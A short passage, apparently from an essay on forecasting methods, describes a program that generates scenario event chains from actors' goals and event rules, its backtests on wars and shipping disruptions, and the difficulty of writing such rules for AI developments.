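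In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) have a computer generate the paths. They criticise cross-impact balance and morphological analysis for producing end states without the events that lead to them. In their system, an analyst lists the actors, what each one wants, and possible events with the conditions each requires. The program then works out which outcomes the actors could reach within a fixed number of events, and gives a chain of events for each.

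In one test, the program started from relations between six countries on 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events. It produced scenarios in which five of the 15 possible pairs went to war, including all three pairs that did go to war by the start of 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time. But knowing which countries were hostile would improve those odds, and Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote the rules after the wars had begun. In a second test, on shipping routes, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

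The program fixes two problems with the matrix, whose stories never cross from one quadrant to another and are usually too much work for a group to redo. Once the rules are written, an analyst can run them again whenever the news changes. Writing the rules takes the most work, and it is much harder for AI than for wars and shipping. Rules written in early 2025 would have produced the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models only if their writer had already thought of export controls being used that way.
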